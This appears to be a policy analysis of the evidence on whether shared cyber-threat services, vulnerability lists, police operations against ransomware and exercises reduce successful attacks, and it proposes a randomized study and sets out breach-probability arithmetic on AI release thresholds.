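Since 2016 the US cyber agency has run a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing, which lets computers exchange signs of an attack, such as the address of a server that sends out malicious software. Foreign governments and companies can take part. The law requires public auditors to report on the service every two years, and DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives the following counts, which include defensive measures as well as signs of attack.

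| Year | Items shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The service shared almost ten times as much in 2024 as in 2023, mostly because of one cybersecurity company that joined in March 2024. The company added more than 4 million items to each of two collections, which was 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. Without it, the year's total would have been no more than about 2.3 million. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports an earlier fall of 93% from 2020 to 2022, which the agency partly attributed to one federal partner that had stopped sharing.

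The service costs about $1 million a month. The cost per item fell from about $11 in 2023 to just over $1 in 2024, almost entirely because one company had joined. This drop doesn't mean the service became ten times better value, because one address that attackers are using today might do more to protect a hospital than a million they abandoned last week.

To find out whether participants benefited, the auditors asked 135 of them for feedback and received ten replies, all from private organisations. Those they interviewed found the service useful and effective in protecting their systems. This is mildly encouraging, but satisfied users are more likely to reply, and the number of participants had fallen by 65% since 2020. The organisations that left could probably say more about the service's weaknesses.

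Older audits point to the same gap. DHS OIG (2022) found that the agency had recruited more participants in 2019 and 2020 but made limited progress on information quality. According to The Record, a later audit found that the agency spent $31 million on information sharing in 2021 and $35 million in 2022 but had no detailed breakdown of the spending, which limited auditors' ability to judge whether the money could have achieved more elsewhere.

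IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a wider review of seven federal departments and offices, concludes that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024 and that agencies received information in a timely and adequate way. However, the Treasury and the office that oversees US intelligence did not use the automated service to receive it. For the Energy Department's part in that review, DOE OIG (2026) likewise found that the department had taken the necessary actions. Congress told the auditors to examine matters such as procedures, security clearances, privacy and barriers to sharing, but did not ask whether attackers succeeded less often. Their reports can therefore show that the channel works and who uses it, but not whether it prevented an attack.

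### Do lists of exploited flaws speed up repairs?

The US cyber agency's public list of flaws under attack is more directly connected to the exposure window. In 2024 the security-ratings company Bitsight reported that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws on the list and 621 days to fix others.

Much of that difference probably has other causes. A flaw is listed because attackers are using it, so it is also in the news, and the software's maker is urging customers to install the fix. A better comparison would follow the same organisations just before and just after a flaw joined the list. If repairs suddenly sped up on the day of listing, with no news or new fix that day, the increase could be attributed to the list.

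Bitsight also found that US federal agencies, which must meet the list's deadlines, were 56% more likely to do so than other organisations, for which the deadlines are only advice. This suggests that binding deadlines work better than advice, although federal agencies also differ from companies in staff and equipment. The result matters for allied governments that rely on joint advice. Even for listed flaws, 174 days is a long time if attackers can use AI to turn a fix into an attack in a day.

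### Police operations against ransomware groups

Joint police operations offer a different kind of evidence because they have clear starting dates and named targets. In February 2024, British, American and other police forces seized servers belonging to LockBit, then the most active ransomware group. Such groups demand payment after locking a victim's files or threatening to publish them. In May 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency reported that LockBit's average monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73%.

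This large drop came soon after the operation, and most of it is hard to explain any other way. But LockBit rented its software to independent criminals, who could move to a competitor. If LockBit had carried out a fifth of all ransomware attacks, a 73% cut in its attacks would reduce the total by at most 15%, or by only about 7% if half of the missing attacks reappeared under other names.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, first estimated that victims paid about $814 million in ransoms in 2024, down 35% from $1.25 billion in 2023. Another large group, ALPHV, also shut down in March 2024 after apparently cheating its own partners, so police action can't explain all of that decline. For 2025, Chainalysis estimated payments of about $820 million, although criminals said they had attacked roughly 50% more victims. Fewer victims may be paying, which would make the crime less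 profitable. But a hospital that refuses to pay may still have to cancel operations, so payments can fall while the damage grows.

Of these results, the LockBit figures come closest to showing that an allied operation reduced successful attacks, at least by one group for several months. They provide little evidence about AI. The operation worked because investigators found particular people and servers, and they may have fewer of either to find when a criminal runs a downloaded AI model on a private computer.

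### Exercises and restricted models

Every year NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia organises Locked Shields, an exercise in which national teams defend the networks of an imaginary country against simulated attacks. About 4,000 people from 41 countries took part in 2025. The organisers score the teams on how well they keep services running and handle reports and legal questions.

Exercise scores rank teams against each other on one scenario. The organisers change the networks and attacks each year, so a higher score than last year's does not necessarily mean that a team has improved. Teams also know that an attack is coming, unlike a real target such as a town council. An exercise can reveal that two countries use incompatible report formats or that nobody answers the phone at night, which the participants can then correct. Exercises measure readiness, which should reduce harm, but the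 scores do not measure that reduction.

A more pressing question is whether defenders who use restricted AI models end up safer than similar defenders who do not. Anthropic's figures for Project Glasswing count the flaws that its partners found and some that they fixed, but do not compare the partners with organisations that lacked access. A simple comparison would be misleading because Anthropic chose partners that met its security requirements, so they probably already suffered fewer breaches than other organisations.

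The US order of June 2026 accidentally created a fairer comparison. From 26 June, some American organisations had Claude Mythos 5 again while foreign partners were still waiting. Anthropic could compare how quickly the two groups found and fixed flaws before the order, during the gap and afterwards. The result would be rough, since the gap was short, some partners still had the older Mythos Preview, and many had a backlog of earlier findings. It would still be more informative than a total count of flaws.

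### A study that could isolate the effect

Trends in successful attacks cannot show on their own whether joint arrangements work. Suppose successful attacks on hospitals would have doubled because AI makes them cheaper, but shared warnings stop a third of them. Successful attacks still rise by a third, so the arrangement looks useless even though it prevented many attacks. Comparing members with non-members would overstate the benefit if the best-defended organisations are the most eager to join.

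Researchers could avoid both problems by randomly choosing which organisations receive the joint service first. Several allied cyber agencies would recruit hospitals, water companies and town councils that want to join. Half would receive the service immediately and the rest six or twelve months later. Both groups would continue to receive their own government's warnings, so the study would measure what allied cooperation adds. The agencies would also tell everyone immediately about an attack under way, because it would be wrong to withhold an urgent warning for an experiment. Delaying extra help is easier to defend, since no agency could serve every organisation on the first day.

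Organisations that get more warnings will look harder for intruders and may therefore report more breaches. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers should monitor both groups in the same way and use outside investigators who do not know which group an organisation belongs to. Organisations that share a supplier should join at the same time. Otherwise, a repair for one could protect the others and hide the benefit, or attackers could move on to those still waiting, which would exaggerate it.

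The main difficulty is the number of organisations needed. Breaches are fairly rare in any one place, so chance has a large influence on the result. With the usual statistical standards, the study would need roughly the following numbers:

| Effect to detect | Organisations in each group |
|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a breach falls from 10% to 5% | 430 |
| Yearly chance of a breach falls from 10% to 7.5% | 2,000 |
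| Exposure window shrinks by 10 days, if windows typically vary by 30 days | 140 |

Grouping organisations by supplier would raise all three figures. The exposure window is therefore the best main measure for a first study. Researchers could collect data on breaches and damage at the same time and combine them across several countries. They should also publish their plan beforehand, so that no government can pick whichever measure happened to improve.

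A new US programme could be a good place to try this. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes Gold Eagle, a Treasury clearinghouse through which companies and agencies are meant to find and patch flaws quickly. If the Treasury admitted organisations in random order, it could measure the benefit from the start, and allied agencies could add hospitals of their own. Industry groups say the programme depends on the information-sharing law that expires in December, so a study of a year or more would need Congress to extend the law for longer.

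Exercises could answer a narrower question much sooner, without putting any hospital at risk. The organisers of Locked Shields could give half the teams a restricted AI model, or an early warning from an ally, and measure how long each team takes to find and remove an intruder. With fewer than 20 teams, the organisers would have to repeat the test over several rounds, and the result would apply to alert professionals rather than to a clinic with one technician.

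### Defence without agreed AI thresholds

Allies can improve their defences without agreeing on when an AI model is too dangerous to release. The weak ally in the example becomes safer if it disconnects old machines and installs fixes sooner. Police forces acted against LockBit without a common AI policy, and the Five Eyes agencies issued their advice in June without one. The evidence that such cooperation reduces harm is still limited, but none of it suggests that allies must agree on a threshold first.

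The allies would still have no joint influence over how fast the danger grows. Suppose one of them permits the release of a model that doubles every ally's chance of a breach, to 10%, 10% and 60%. The chance of at least one breach rises from 36.8% to 67.6%. If a joint programme then halves the weak ally's chance to 30%, the overall figure falls to 43.3%, which is still higher than before the release.

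If they had agreed to hold the model back for a year and used the time to help the weak ally, the overall chance would have been 23.3% during that year. It would still have risen to 43.3% once the model came out, so the delay would have made one year much safer without giving permanent protection. Even that year would not have been much safer if attackers could have got a similar model elsewhere, or if the restriction had also kept the model from the defenders who needed it to prepare.
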